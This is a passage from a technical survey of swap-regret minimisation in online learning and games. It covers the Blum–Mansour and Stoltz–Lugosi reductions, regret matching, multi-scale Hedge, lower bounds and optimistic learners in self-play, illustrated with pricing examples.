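The best choice is η = √(N ln N / T), which gives a swap regret of at most 2√(TN ln N). For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound falls from 0.30 to 0.096 per round. The learning rate is √N times the rate that suits a single copy of Hedge (0.048 instead of 0.015 here), which partly offsets the slower learning that the scaling causes.

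Blum and Mansour reach the same order of growth by tuning each copy separately. A copy tuned to its own Tᵢ has regret of order √(Tᵢ ln N). The sum of these terms is largest when all the Tᵢ are equal, in which case each copy contributes √((T/N) ln N) and the total is √(TN ln N). Because the learner does not know in advance how often it will play each action, the copies adjust their own learning rates as payoffs arrive. Separate tuning helps most when the learner concentrates on a few actions. If it spends nearly all its time on two of its ten actions, the main term is close to √(2T ln N) instead of √(10T ln N).

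### The role of the fixed point

Suppose the learner in the worked round had skipped step 2 and played (0.5, 0.5), and the payoffs had been 1.0 for A and 0.2 for B. The learner's expected payoff would have been 0.60. The copies, with payoffs scaled by 0.5 each, would have had expected payoffs of 0.46 and 0.22, a total of 0.68. Low regret for the copies would then imply only that 0.68 was close to what the best replacement rule would have earned. The full difference of 0.08 would add to the learner's regret, and if gaps of this size recurred, swap regret would grow in proportion to T. Playing the stationary distribution makes the gap zero in every round, whatever the payoffs.

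Stoltz and Lugosi independently found a different conversion that uses a fixed point more directly. A replacement rule φ turns one mixed strategy into another by moving the probability on each action i to φ(i). They run a single low-external-regret algorithm, such as Hedge, to choose among replacement rules instead of actions. Its weights define an average rule, and the learner plays a mixed strategy that this average rule leaves unchanged, so applying the average rule would have gained nothing in that round. The algorithm's external-regret guarantee means that the average rule earns nearly as much as the best single rule, so the best single rule could not have gained much either.

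With K rules, the regret bound is 2√(T ln K). Including all N^N replacement rules gives 2√(TN ln N), the same bound as before, but the learner would have to store ten billion weights for ten actions. If the learner includes only the rules that replace one action with one other, it needs N(N − 1) weights. This keeps internal regret low, but the resulting bound on swap regret is worse by a factor of √N, as Blum and Mansour point out. Their construction covers all the rules with only N² weights, because a replacement rule consists of one choice per action and each copy of Hedge handles one of those choices. Stoltz and Lugosi's method works for any convex loss function, while Blum and Mansour's requires losses that are linear in the learner's probabilities.

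Hazan and Kale, in *Computational Equivalence of Fixed Points and No Regret Algorithms, and Convergence*, prove that the fixed point is unavoidable in a general setting, where a learner chooses points from any bounded convex set and has regret against any finite set of continuous rules for changing those points. An efficient low-regret algorithm exists for such a set of rules if and only if the fixed points of the rules' weighted averages can be approximated efficiently.

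One direction extends the method just described. For the other direction, suppose an algorithm has low regret against a set of rules, and take any weighted average φ of them. In each round, give the algorithm's current choice x a payoff of 0, and let payoffs rise at rate 1 in the direction from x to φ(x). Applying φ would then gain the distance between x and φ(x). If that distance were at least ε in all T rounds, total regret would be at least εT, which contradicts the low-regret guarantee once T is large enough. Running the algorithm against these payoffs therefore eventually produces an x that φ moves by less than ε, which is an approximate fixed point of φ.

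Finding a fixed point is easy for replacement rules, because p = pQ is a system of linear equations. For general continuous rules, it can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. If the set of rules includes a map whose fixed points are the Nash equilibria of a game, then achieving low regret against that set is equally hard, by Hazan and Kale's theorem.

### The cost of each round

The Blum–Mansour learner updates N² weights per round, compared with N for plain Hedge, and must also find p. Finding p exactly by standard elimination takes on the order of N³ operations, or about a million for a hundred actions. This is easy for a seller choosing among a hundred prices, but infeasible when each action is a complete strategy for a game like poker. Yu's *Time Efficient Swap Regret Minimization* proposes estimating p by sampling, which would reduce the work to order N operations per round.

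An approximate solution to p = pQ is enough. If p and pQ differ by a total of δ across the actions, the copies' combined payoff differs from the learner's by at most δ in that round. Hazan and Kale allow an error of 1/√t in round t. These errors add up to at most 2√T over T rounds, so regret still grows no faster than √T for a fixed number of actions.

A simple way to approximate p is to start from any distribution and repeatedly multiply it by Q, which takes on the order of N² operations each time. In the worked example, starting from (0.5, 0.5) gives (0.6, 0.4), then (0.66, 0.34), and each multiplication removes 40% of the remaining distance to (0.75, 0.25). The previous round's p is a good starting point because Q changes little between rounds when η is small. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) avoids computing a stationary distribution by running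 Hedge on several time scales.

### Learning from bandit feedback

When the learner sees only the payoff of the action it played, it has to estimate the payoffs it passes to the copies. Suppose it draws action k from p and observes u(k). It uses the same estimate as Exp3, scaled as before, so copy i receives p(i) u(k)/p(k) for action k and zero for the others. On average over the learner's draws, this matches what copy i would receive under full information.

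If the learner in the worked round draws B and receives 1.0, its estimate for B is 1.0/0.25 = 4. Copy A receives 0.75 × 4 = 3 for action B, and copy B receives 0.25 × 4 = 1. The learner draws B in a quarter of such rounds, so the copies receive 0.75 and 0.25 on average for action B, as in the table.

Blum and Mansour also give each copy a share of the payoff actually earned. Copy i's share is p(i) q(i, k) u(k)/p(k), and the shares add up to u(k) because p is stationary. In the example, the payoff is 1.0, of which copy A gets 0.3 and copy B gets 0.7.

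The action k is drawn from p, not from copy i's own distribution, so a copy can receive feedback about an action that it would almost never have chosen, as Blum and Mansour point out. A standard bandit guarantee assumes that the algorithm draws its own actions, so it need not apply here. Auer and colleagues' analysis of Exp3 does cover this case, so Exp3 can serve as the copy. Exp3 also explores uniformly some of the time, which gives each action at least some minimum probability in every row of Q. Because p is a weighted average of the rows, it gives each action at least that probability too.

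With these copies, swap regret is at most of order N√(NT log N). Blum and Mansour credit Stoltz with an improvement to N√(T log N), which is still √N times the full-information bound.

### Regret matching

For each pair of actions j and k, a regret-matching player keeps track of D(j, k), the average amount per round that it would have gained by playing k every time it played j. Suppose its last action was j. In the next round, it switches to each other action k with probability

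max(D(j, k), 0) / c,

and otherwise plays j again. The constant c must be large enough that the player always has some chance of repeating its last action. With payoffs between 0 and 1, any c greater than N − 1 will do.

Suppose the player has the record from the A, B, C example after 100 rounds, 50 with A and 50 with B. Playing C instead of A would have earned 0.5 more in each of those 50 rounds, so D(A, C) = 0.25. Every other replacement would have lost money. With c = 3, a player whose last action was A switches to C with probability 0.25/3, or about 8%, and otherwise repeats A. If its last action was B, it always repeats B.

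The best learning rate η for Hedge depends on how long the game will last. Regret matching needs no learning rate because D is an average. Round t can change each D(j, k) by at most 2/t, so the influence of a single round shrinks as play continues. The constant c affects how readily the player switches and how fast play converges, but Hart and Mas-Colell prove convergence for every sufficiently large c. The player must know the range of its payoffs to choose a suitable c.

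The rule also takes little computation and doesn't require solving any equations. If the player stores total gains and divides by the number of rounds only when it needs an average, then in each round it updates just the N − 1 totals for the action it played.

If every player uses regret matching, the empirical distribution of play converges to the set of correlated equilibria with probability 1. In a long game, average regrets change so slowly that the switching probabilities are almost constant over many rounds. Over those rounds, each player's action frequencies are therefore close to the stationary distribution of its switching matrix. The players also switch independently of one another during those rounds. Regret matching thus approximates a fixed point over time instead of solving for one in each round.

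The chance of repeating the last action is essential. Suppose two players each choose left or right and are paid only if they match. If they start mismatched and each switches whenever it has positive regret, they both switch every round and never match. If each has some chance of repeating its last action, eventually only one switches and they match.

Unlike the Blum–Mansour learner, however, a regret-matching player has no guarantee against hostile opponents. Because it usually repeats its last action, an opponent can exploit it. Take two actions and c = 2, and suppose that in every round the opponent makes the player's last action pay 0 and the other action pay 1. Let r be the player's regret for each of the two replacements in the long run, so that it switches with probability r/2. Each action is the last one played in half the rounds. The player misses a payoff of 1 when it stays and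 gains 1 when it switches, so r must satisfy

r = ½(1 − r/2) − ½(r/2).

The solution is r = 1/3. The player switches in one round in six and averages 1/6 per round, while swapping its two actions in every round would have earned 5/6. Its swap regret stays near 2/3 per round indefinitely, so simple regret matching is not a no-swap-regret learner in the sense used here. However, Hart and Mas-Colell report that its guarantee extends to opponents whose choices depend only weakly on any one of the player's past actions.

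Hart and Mas-Colell also give a version that works against any opponents. Instead of switching from its last action, the player draws every action from the stationary distribution of the switching matrix. This distribution satisfies, for every action j,

Σₖ p(k) D⁺(k, j) = p(j) Σₖ D⁺(j, k),

where D⁺ is D with negative values replaced by zero. The constant c cancels out, so this version has no parameters at all. In the exploitation example the two regrets are equal, so the player would choose each action with probability ½, and the opponent could no longer predict its next move from its last one.

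The proof uses Blackwell's approachability theorem, a result about steering a vector of average payoffs into a target set. The main step is short. Let V be the sum of the squares of all the positive total regrets, where the total regret for the pair (j, k) is t × D(j, k) after t rounds. The expected change in V in one round has a part proportional to

Σ D⁺(j, k) p(j) [u(k) − u(j)],

where the sum runs over all pairs. In this sum, the coefficient of each payoff u(j) is the left side of the stationarity condition minus the right side, which is zero. What remains is at most the sum of the squares of the round's changes in regret. Only the N − 1 regrets for the action just played can change, each by at most 1, so V grows by at most N − 1 per round on average.

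After T rounds, V is therefore at most (N − 1)T on average. Swap regret is a sum of at most N of these total regrets, one for each action, so its expected value is at most √(N(N − 1)T), slightly less than N√T. For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 0.095 per round, close to the Blum–Mansour bound of 0.096. For a hundred actions, it is 0.995, which is nearly useless when payoffs are between 0 and 1, while the Blum–Mansour bound is 0.43. Both methods play a stationary distribution, but the Blum–Mansour method builds the matrix from Hedge's exponential weights instead of from the regrets themselves, so its bound grows more slowly with the number of actions.

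Regret matching also has a bandit version, in which the player estimates the payoff it would have received by playing k instead of j. It uses the rounds in which it played k, multiplying each payoff by the probability it gave j in that round divided by the probability it gave k. Hart and Mas-Colell prove in *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* that, with this change, every limit point of the record is a correlated equilibrium, even if the players know only their own actions and the payoffs they have received.

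## How many rounds are needed against any opponents

The Blum–Mansour guarantee limits total swap regret to 2√(TN ln N), so average swap regret is at most of order √(N ln N / T) and falls to ε within about N ln N / ε² rounds. Hedge needs only about ln N / ε² rounds to bring its average external regret down to ε, so low swap regret takes N times as long.

The table shows these rates for 100 actions, along with the earlier bandit bound of order N√(T log N). It omits constant factors, which would double the errors in the first two columns.

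| Rounds | Hedge, external regret | Blum–Mansour, swap regret | Bandit feedback, swap regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.021 | 0.21 | above 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.0068 | 0.068 | 0.68 |
| 1 million | 0.0021 | 0.021 | 0.21 |
| 10 million | 0.00068 | 0.0068 | 0.068 |

Guaranteeing an average swap regret of 0.1 with 100 prices takes about 46,000 rounds. That is 32 days for a seller that changes its price once a minute, but 126 years for one that changes it once a day. The number of actions grows quickly when a seller makes several decisions together. Five products with ten possible prices each give 100,000 combinations, and the same guarantee takes 115 million rounds, or about 219 years at one round a minute. These counts are for the worst possible opponents, and regret can fall much sooner against others.

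Blum and Mansour left open whether a learner could avoid the factor of N. In 2023, two groups independently found that it can, if ε is fixed and regret is computed from the learner's mixed strategies.

### Hedge on several time scales

The algorithms of Dagan and colleagues and of Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, are almost the same. Both run copies of Hedge at L levels, where each copy goes through B steps and the game lasts T = B^L rounds. With B = 10 and L = 3, the game has 1,000 rounds and works as follows:

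1. At level 1, a single copy of Hedge runs for the whole game but changes its distribution only every 100 rounds. When it updates, it treats the average payoffs over those 100 rounds as the payoffs of one round.
2. At level 2, a new copy starts every 100 rounds and updates every 10 rounds, again using average payoffs.
3. At level 3, a new copy starts every 10 rounds and updates after every round.
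4. In each round, the learner takes the current distributions at the three levels and plays their average.

A copy at level j runs for T/B^(j−1) rounds and keeps each of its distributions for T/B^j rounds, so it takes B steps. The average payoffs it receives at each step lie between 0 and 1. Hedge's usual guarantee therefore applies, and the copy's average external regret is at most δ = 2√(ln N / B).

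To see why this keeps swap regret low, let Gⱼ be the average payoff per round from playing the best fixed action in each block of T/B^j rounds. G₀ is the average payoff of the best single action for the whole game, and G_L is the average payoff from choosing the best action in every round.

Each copy at level j has low external regret over a block of T/B^(j−1) rounds, so level j as a whole earns at least Gⱼ₋₁ − δ. Now apply any replacement rule to its play. The copy's distribution stays fixed for T/B^j rounds at a time, so over those rounds the rule produces another fixed distribution, which cannot earn more than the best fixed action in that block. Level j with replacements therefore earns at most Gⱼ, and the rule gains at most

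Gⱼ − Gⱼ₋₁ + δ.

The learner gives equal weight to all levels, so its total gain from the rule is the average of these gains. Adding them up cancels every intermediate G:

average swap regret ≤ (G_L − G₀)/L + δ ≤ 1/L + δ.

In the A, B, C example, the payoffs alternate between odd and even rounds. The best fixed action in any block with an even number of rounds is C, which averages 0.5, while choosing the best action in every round would average 0.75. With B = 10 and L = 3, G₀, G₁ and G₂ are all 0.5 and G₃ is 0.75. Apart from Hedge's error δ, replacements can gain up to 0.25 at level 3 and nothing at the other two levels, so the average gain over the three levels is at most 0.083 + δ. An opponent could make replacements profitable at every level only by varying payoffs on every time scale, and the total gain would still be limited because payoffs never exceed 1.

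The argument depends on the slow updates. If the copy at level 1 changed its distribution every round, a replacement rule might choose almost the best action in each round. The only general limit on the gain at level 1 would then be G_L − G₀ + δ, and the terms of the sum would no longer cancel.

Peng and Rubinstein set L = 2/ε and B = 16 ln N / ε², which makes 1/L and δ each equal to ε/2. The number of rounds is then

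T = (16 ln N / ε²)^(2/ε).

For a fixed ε, the number of rounds needed grows only as a power of ln N. Almost all the updates happen at the last level, and Dagan and colleagues show that each round averages order N operations, compared with at least N² for Blum–Mansour.

### When several time scales help

The multi-scale count has 1/ε in its exponent, so halving ε more than squares it, while the Blum–Mansour count only quadruples. In the rows without constants, the table uses N ln N / ε² for Blum–Mansour and (ln N / ε²)^(1/ε) for the multi-scale method.

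| Rounds needed | N = 100, ε = 0.1 | N = 1 billion, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Blum–Mansour, without constants | 46,000 | 3.3 × 10¹¹ |
| Several time scales, without constants | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Blum–Mansour, with constants | 184,000 | 1.3 × 10¹² |
| Several time scales, with constants | 2 × 10⁷⁷ | 6 × 10²⁹ |

With a hundred actions, the multi-scale method is useless at this accuracy. With a billion actions and a much looser target, it appears to need fewer rounds than Blum–Mansour only if the constants are left out. Using five levels instead of eight would reduce the last figure to about 4 × 10²² rounds, which is still far too many. Even with five levels, the method needs fewer rounds than Blum–Mansour at ε = 0.25 only when there are more than about 10²¹ actions.

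Dagan and colleagues give the general condition that ε must be much larger than log log N / log N. It comes from comparing the main terms of the two counts, since (ln N)^(1/ε) is smaller than N only if ε exceeds ln ln N / ln N. For a hundred actions, this threshold is 0.33, or a third of the payoff range. For any fixed number of actions, Blum–Mansour eventually does better, because its error falls as 1/√T while the multi-scale error falls only as about 1/log T.

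Action sets larger than 10²¹ occur in sequential games such as poker, where a complete strategy specifies a move for every situation the player might face. With 100 situations and two moves in each, there are about 10³⁰ strategies, but ln N is only 69. Some algorithms keep external regret low in such games by working through the game tree without listing the strategies. Dagan and colleagues prove that any algorithm with low external regret can replace Hedge at each level. For any fixed ε, this gives a way to compute an ε-correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the tree, which was a long-standing open problem. The method also covers some infinite action sets, for which the Blum–Mansour construction would need infinitely many copies.

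### Committing to one action per round

These multi-scale guarantees apply to the learner's mixed strategies, but a seller posts a single price in each round. In *A Tight Lower Bound and Efficient Reduction for Swap Regret*, Ito (2020) proves a lower bound of order √(TN log N) on swap regret, which matches the Blum–Mansour upper bound up to a constant factor. Peng and Rubinstein explain that Ito's bound, like an earlier lower bound of order √(TN) by Blum and Mansour, is for learners that play a single action in each round against opponents that adapt to their past play.

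An example with random payoffs roughly explains the formula. Suppose every action's payoff in every round is an independent fair coin toss, and the learner plays each of its N actions in T/N rounds. Over the rounds where it plays a given action, the best of the N alternatives beats the average total payoff by roughly √((T/N) ln N). Summing over the N actions gives √(TN ln N). The learner could avoid most of this regret by playing only a few actions, so to force it, an opponent has to give the learner a reason to play many.

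The sampling error between P, the average of the players' mixed strategies, and D, the record of their actual moves, is also of order √(N ln N / T). In the example with a billion actions, 1.2 × 10¹⁰ rounds might be enough to make P a 0.25-correlated equilibrium. But the bound on the sampling error would still be about 1.9, which is too large to guarantee anything about D when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The Blum–Mansour column in the first table therefore applies to a record of posted prices, and no learner can improve on it by more than a constant factor against every opponent.

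### Why rounds grow exponentially as the error shrinks

Even for mixed strategies, no learner can avoid the exponential dependence on 1/ε when the number of actions is very large. Both 2023 papers prove this with an opponent that draws the whole sequence of payoffs before the game starts, so it never reacts to the learner.

Dagan and colleagues build their sequence from a binary tree with one leaf for each round. Suppose for now that every node of the tree is an action. In round t, the opponent picks one node on the path from the root to leaf t, gives that action a reward of 1 and gives all the others 0. The probabilities of picking each node increase down the path in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 and so on. In a game of four rounds, each path has three nodes, which the opponent picks with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

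Suppose the learner plays the root in the first two rounds. The root's left child is on the path in both rounds and earns 1/3 on average, compared with 1/6 for the root, so the learner would have gained by playing the left child instead. But the learner can cancel this regret by also playing the root in the last two rounds, when the left child earns nothing and the root still earns 1/6. Replacing the root with the left child in all four rounds would then gain nothing.

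To prevent this, the opponent assigns two actions to each node. At the start, only the first can earn a reward. Halfway through the rounds in which the node is on the path, the opponent tosses a coin, and if it lands heads, only the second action can earn a reward from then on. If the root switches to its second action, its first action earns nothing in the second half of the game, so playing it there no longer cancels the regret from the first half. The left child has its own coin toss, so with probability 1/4 the root switches and the left child does not. In that case, the first actions of the root and the left child can earn rewards in exactly the same rounds, and the left child's reward is larger. The learner cannot wait for the outcome, because the regret builds up before the coin toss.

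Playing a leaf does not help the learner either. Each leaf is on the path in only one round, so a replacement rule can swap it for whichever action earned a reward in that round. Nodes off the path earn nothing. The construction therefore keeps average swap regret above a constant divided by (log T)⁶ as long as there are at least four times as many actions as rounds. To bring average swap regret below ε, the learner needs a number of rounds exponential in ε^(−1/6). If the opponent can adapt to the learner's play, a different construction by Dagan and colleagues raises the exponent to order ε^(−1/3).

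Peng and Rubinstein prove a stronger lower bound for an opponent that does not adapt. When N is large enough, total swap regret is at least of order T/log T, so the number of rounds must be exponential in 1/ε itself. This is close to the (log N)^(1/ε) growth of the multi-scale algorithms, which leaves little room for a better method at that scale.

When there are fewer actions than rounds, Dagan and colleagues use a tree with N/4 leaves and keep the path fixed for 4T/N rounds at a time. In every round, they toss a new coin to decide which of the current leaf's two actions can give a reward. With 100 actions and a million rounds, there are 25 leaves with 40,000 rounds each. One of a leaf's two actions will end up ahead by about √40,000 = 200 by chance, and the learner cannot know in advance which one. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this adds up to a swap regret of 5,000 over the 25 leaves,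 or 0.005 per round. In general, average swap regret is at least of order min(1, √(N/T)), again up to logarithmic factors.

Those logarithmic factors matter for small games. The proven minimum number of rounds is of order N / (ε² log¹⁰ N), and for a hundred actions log¹⁰ N is about 4 million. The theorem therefore shows how the required number of rounds grows with N, but it does not rule out a much faster learner on a grid of a hundred prices if regret is computed from mixed strategies. Ito's bound, which applies to learners that commit to one price in each round, does not have this limitation.

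### When only the chosen action's payoff is visible

With bandit feedback, the best earlier algorithms need about N² log N / ε² rounds, or 4.6 million for a hundred actions and ε = 0.1. This is a factor of N above the lower bound of N log N / ε², which is the same as with full information when the learner commits to one action.

Dagan and colleagues close most of this gap for fixed ε by adapting the multi-scale method. Each step at the last level now lasts N rounds instead of one. In every round, the learner picks one of the L levels at random, draws an action from that level's current distribution, and stores the payoff for that level's copy. By the time a copy updates, it has a number of samples at least proportional to N/L, from which it estimates the payoffs of all the actions with a variant of Exp3. The number of rounds is

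N × (log N / ε)^O(1/ε),

where O(1/ε) stands for some constant times 1/ε.

For a fixed ε, a learner that commits to one action therefore needs only a power of log N times as many rounds with bandit feedback as with full information. The gap is larger for external regret, which takes about log N rounds with full information and at least order N with bandit feedback. It is smaller for swap regret because a learner that has to commit already needs order N rounds with full information. But the exponent again makes the method impractical at ε = 0.1, where the older bound of 4.6 million rounds is far lower.

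### Continuous choices and sequential games

Despite the factor of N, a finer price grid need not slow learning if nearby actions have similar payoffs. Suppose the learner chooses a number between 0 and 1, and its loss in each round is a convex function of that number with slope at most 1. On a grid of N points, rounding adds up to about 1/N to the regret per round, and learning adds about √(N/T). Setting N = T^(1/3) balances the two and gives a total swap regret of about T^(2/3). *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (Hu, Schneider and Wu, 2026) reduces this to order √T log T and shows that no learner can do better than order √T.

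No fixed grid can keep the total error near √T for both predictable and noisy losses. If the loss is always the distance to the same point, and that point lies midway between two grid points, the learner loses half the gap in every round. Keeping the total near √T then requires about √T grid points, or 1,000 for a million rounds. But if the losses are noisy, every grid point the learner uses adds random error, as in the coin-toss example. Using 1,000 points equally often would give a total error of about √(1,000 × 1,000,000), or 32,000, compared with a target of about 1,000. Hu and colleagues get around this conflict by using grids of several widths at once, with fine ones when the losses are predictable and coarse ones when they are noisy.

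This improvement does not carry over to markets where the cheapest seller serves all the demand, because a seller's profit there falls to zero as soon as its price exceeds the lowest rival price. The improvement could apply where products differ and profit is a smooth, concave function of the seller's own price.

The rate also depends on the shape of the choice set. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) proves that for general convex sets in d dimensions, even regret against linear replacement rules can be of order d√T. For mixed strategies over d actions, the corresponding bound is √(Td log d).

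Sequential games are harder still when the target error is small. In these games, strategies that share many moves often lead to the same outcomes, and until recently it was not known whether a learner could use this structure to avoid exponential growth in the number of rounds. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) rule this out in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*. They prove that there are arbitrarily large decision trees for which the learner's average swap regret stays above ε unless the number of rounds is exponential in the smaller of d^(1/14) and ε^(−1/6), where d is the number of endpoints in the tree.

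Their proof represents the actions in Dagan and colleagues' construction by random strategies in the sequential game. Two such strategies almost never have much in common, so rewarding one barely affects the payoff of the other. The learner also cannot guess a strategy that the opponent has not yet rewarded. The sequential game therefore behaves almost like a game with exponentially many unrelated actions.

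The exponent 1/14 is so small that d^(1/14) reaches 10 only when the tree has 10¹⁴ endpoints, so the theorem does not give a useful minimum number of rounds for games of ordinary size. The theorem does show that no learner can guarantee an error of ε in every sequential game within a number of rounds polynomial in both d and 1/ε. Researchers do not yet know whether a method other than learning can efficiently compute correlated equilibria this accurate in sequential games.

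## Faster convergence when all players use the same kind of learner

Worst-case guarantees allow for opponents who choose their moves to hurt the learner. In self-play, all players run the same kind of algorithm, and an action's expected payoff changes only when the other players change their mixed strategies. Learners with a small learning rate change their strategies gradually, so the last round's payoffs are a good forecast of the next round's. A learner that uses this forecast can have much lower regret. The theory assumes that after each round every player sees the exact expected payoff of each of its actions, computed from the other players' mixed strategies rather than the actions they drew.

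### Counting the last payoff twice

Optimistic Hedge is Hedge with the last round's payoffs counted twice, the second time as a forecast of the coming round. It plays action a with probability proportional to

exp(η (Uₜ₋₁(a) + uₜ₋₁(a))).

In the earlier example, with η = ln 2 and total payoffs of 3 for A and 1 for B, plain Hedge plays A with probability 0.8. If the last round paid 0 for A and 1 for B, optimistic Hedge uses totals of 3 and 2 instead, and plays A with probability 2/3.

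Plain Hedge gains nothing comparable from self-play. Chen and Peng (2020), in *Hedging in games*, prove that for any learning rate there is a two-player game with two actions each in which one player's regret reaches order √T. They use three games:

- If η is below about 1/√T, they choose a game where one action is always better. The learner starts with probability 0.4 on that action and takes about 1/η rounds to move away from the worse one.
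- If η is at least 3, they choose a game where both players want to pick different actions. Both start with the same mixed strategy, so they always lean the same way, and both overshoot to the other action in every round. Regret then grows in proportion to T.
- For rates in between, they use Matching Pennies, where Hedge drifts towards playing one side almost every time. Late in the game, one player is stuck near a single side for about √T rounds, and during that time one player keeps losing.

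### Variation against movement

Let vₜ be the largest change in any action's payoff from one round to the next, and let dₜ be the total change in the learner's probabilities, added up over its actions. For any sequence of payoffs, optimistic Hedge satisfies

external regret ≤ (2 ln N)/η + η Σₜ vₜ² − (1/4η) Σₜ dₜ².

The middle term is the regret added by wrong forecasts. The last term is negative because a learner with good forecasts moves towards better actions before their payoffs arrive, which reduces its regret. Syrgkanis, Agarwal and colleagues introduced inequalities of this form in 2015 and used them to prove that external regret in self-play is at most of order T^(1/4).

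Chen and Peng carried the T^(1/4) rate over to swap regret by using optimistic Hedge for the copies in the Blum–Mansour construction. The inequality holds for arbitrary payoffs, so it applies to each copy. But copy i receives payoffs multiplied by p(i), and these change whenever the learner's own strategy changes, even if the game's payoffs stay still. In their bound, the learner's own movement is therefore a cost:

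swap regret ≤ (2N ln N)/η + 2η Σₜ (dₜ² + vₜ²).

The next step is to show that the learner's strategy changes slowly. Each copy's strategy does, but the learner plays a stationary distribution of the copies' matrix, which can change a lot when the matrix changes only slightly. Suppose there are two actions, and the probability of switching is 0.001 from A to B and 0.0001 from B to A. The stationary distribution is then (1/11, 10/11). Swapping the two probabilities changes each entry of the matrix by only 0.0009, but the stationary distribution becomes (10/11, 1/11).

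Optimistic Hedge can't make such a jump, because in one round it changes every probability by only a small percentage, and going from 0.0001 to 0.001 is a tenfold increase. Chen and Peng prove that with changes of this kind, the learner's strategy moves by at most order η per round. Each player's payoffs then change by at most order mη, and the bound becomes roughly

(N ln N)/η + η³m²T.

The best learning rate is η = (N ln N / (m²T))^(1/4), which gives swap regret of order √m (N ln N)^(3/4) T^(1/4). For two players, 100 actions and 10 million rounds, it is 0.058, almost nine times the best rate for the worst case. Ignoring constants, the number of rounds needed for an average swap regret of 0.01 falls from 4.6 million to about 340,000.

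### Summing over the players

The T^(1/4) bound assumes that every player moves as fast as its learning rate permits in every round. Play in a fixed game is smoother than that, because payoffs change slowly, the changes themselves change more slowly still, and so on through higher orders. Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich had used this smoothness to bound external regret by a power of log T. *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning for Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player General-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2021) extends their argument to swap regret, with a bound of order log⁴ T.

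A year later, Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues reached log T with a much shorter proof, which uses the negative movement term. They replace Hedge in the copies with a related rule. Hedge's probabilities maximise η times the expected total payoff plus the entropy of the strategy. Their rule replaces the entropy with Σ ln p(a), called a log barrier, which penalises very small probabilities more heavily. It also counts each probability's movement relative to its size, and relative changes are what control the stationary distribution. For player i, with payoffs between −1 and 1, the result is

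swap regret ≤ (2N² ln T)/η + 4η Σₜ vᵢₜ² − (1/(2048Nη)) Σₜ dᵢₜ².

Player i's payoffs change only when others move, so vᵢₜ is at most the sum of the other players' dⱼₜ. Squaring that sum gives at most (m − 1) Σ dⱼₜ², taken over the other players. When the m inequalities are added up, each player's squared movement therefore has a positive coefficient of at most 4η(m − 1)² and a negative one of 1/(2048Nη). At η = 1/(128(m − 1)√N), the positive coefficient is half the negative one, which leaves

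sum of swap regrets ≤ (2mN² ln T)/η − (1/(4096Nη)) × (total squared movement of all players).

Swap regret is never negative, so the right side can't be negative either. The total squared movement is therefore at most 8192mN³ ln T. Putting this back into player i's own inequality gives

swap regret ≤ 256(2m − 1)N^(5/2) ln T.

The same step fails for external regret, because one player's large negative regret could leave room in the sum for a lot of movement.

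A total of order ln T over T rounds means that the players change their strategies more slowly over time, though they need not settle. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues found that in a variant of Shapley's game, the mixed strategies kept circling far from any Nash equilibrium while steadily slowing down.

These learners also bound swap regret against hostile opponents. If a player sees its payoffs vary more than self-play allows, it switches to an ordinary Blum–Mansour learner. The switch adds a term of order √(TN ln N) to the player's swap regret, but it never happens in self-play.

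### Removing the dependence on the length of the game

Two papers from August and September 2026 gave regret bounds that grow more slowly than log T. Tsuchiya's *Sublogarithmic Swap Regret in Multiplayer General-Sum Games via Hybrid Regularization* again uses the Blum–Mansour construction, with a different regulariser in the copies. Ha's *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* gives a bound of order mN² √(log N log T).

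Mai's *Constant Swap Regret in General-Sum Games via Two-Scale Higher-Order Optimism* gives a bound on total swap regret that does not depend on T, so average swap regret falls in proportion to 1/T. Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, describe that bound as polynomial in m and N.

Higher-order optimism means forecasting the next payoff from the recent trend instead of assuming it will equal the last one. If an action paid 0.40, 0.43 and 0.46 in the last three rounds, optimistic Hedge forecasts 0.46, while a second-order forecast extends the trend to 0.49. Forecasts of still higher order also account for changes in the trend.

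### When the faster rates give smaller errors

Better dependence on T has mostly come with worse dependence on N. The table compares the bounds for two players and 100 actions, with constants dropped.

| Source of the bound | Order of swap regret | Average error after 10 million rounds | Rounds until it beats the worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and Mansour (any opponents) | √(TN log N) | 0.0068 | – |
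| Chen and Peng | √m (N log N)^(3/4) T^(1/4) | 0.0008 | 1,800 |
| Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues | mN log N log⁴ T | above 1 | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues | mN^(5/2) log T | 0.32 | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Tsuchiya | mN² √(log N log T) | 0.017 | 7 × 10⁷ |

The log⁴ T row uses the version built on Stoltz and Lugosi's method. With the Blum–Mansour construction, the factor N becomes N⁴.

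At 10 million rounds, the log T bound is almost fifty times weaker than the guarantee against arbitrary opponents. The two are equally strong after about 5 × 10¹⁰ rounds, or about 100,000 years for sellers that change prices once a minute. With the published constants, this takes about 10¹⁵ rounds. The oldest of the fast bounds is the most useful here, because Tsuchiya's becomes stronger only after about 8 × 10¹² rounds and the log T bound only after about 10¹⁹.

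When a bound does not grow with T, the number of rounds it takes to beat the worst-case bound depends heavily on the power of N in its constant. A constant of mN² would take under a million rounds, while mN⁴ would take 9 × 10¹³.

These are all proven upper bounds, so the log T learner may do far better than 0.32 in practice. The comparison shows only that the theorem doesn't guarantee fast convergence on a grid of 100 prices.

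### Constant external regret

Several results from August to November 2026 concern external regret, so they give fast convergence only to coarse correlated equilibrium. Two groups first found learners whose external regret in self-play never exceeds a constant. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar's bound is of order m²¹ log⁴ N, and Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos's is m³ log² N. Both use forecasts whose order grows with the number of players.

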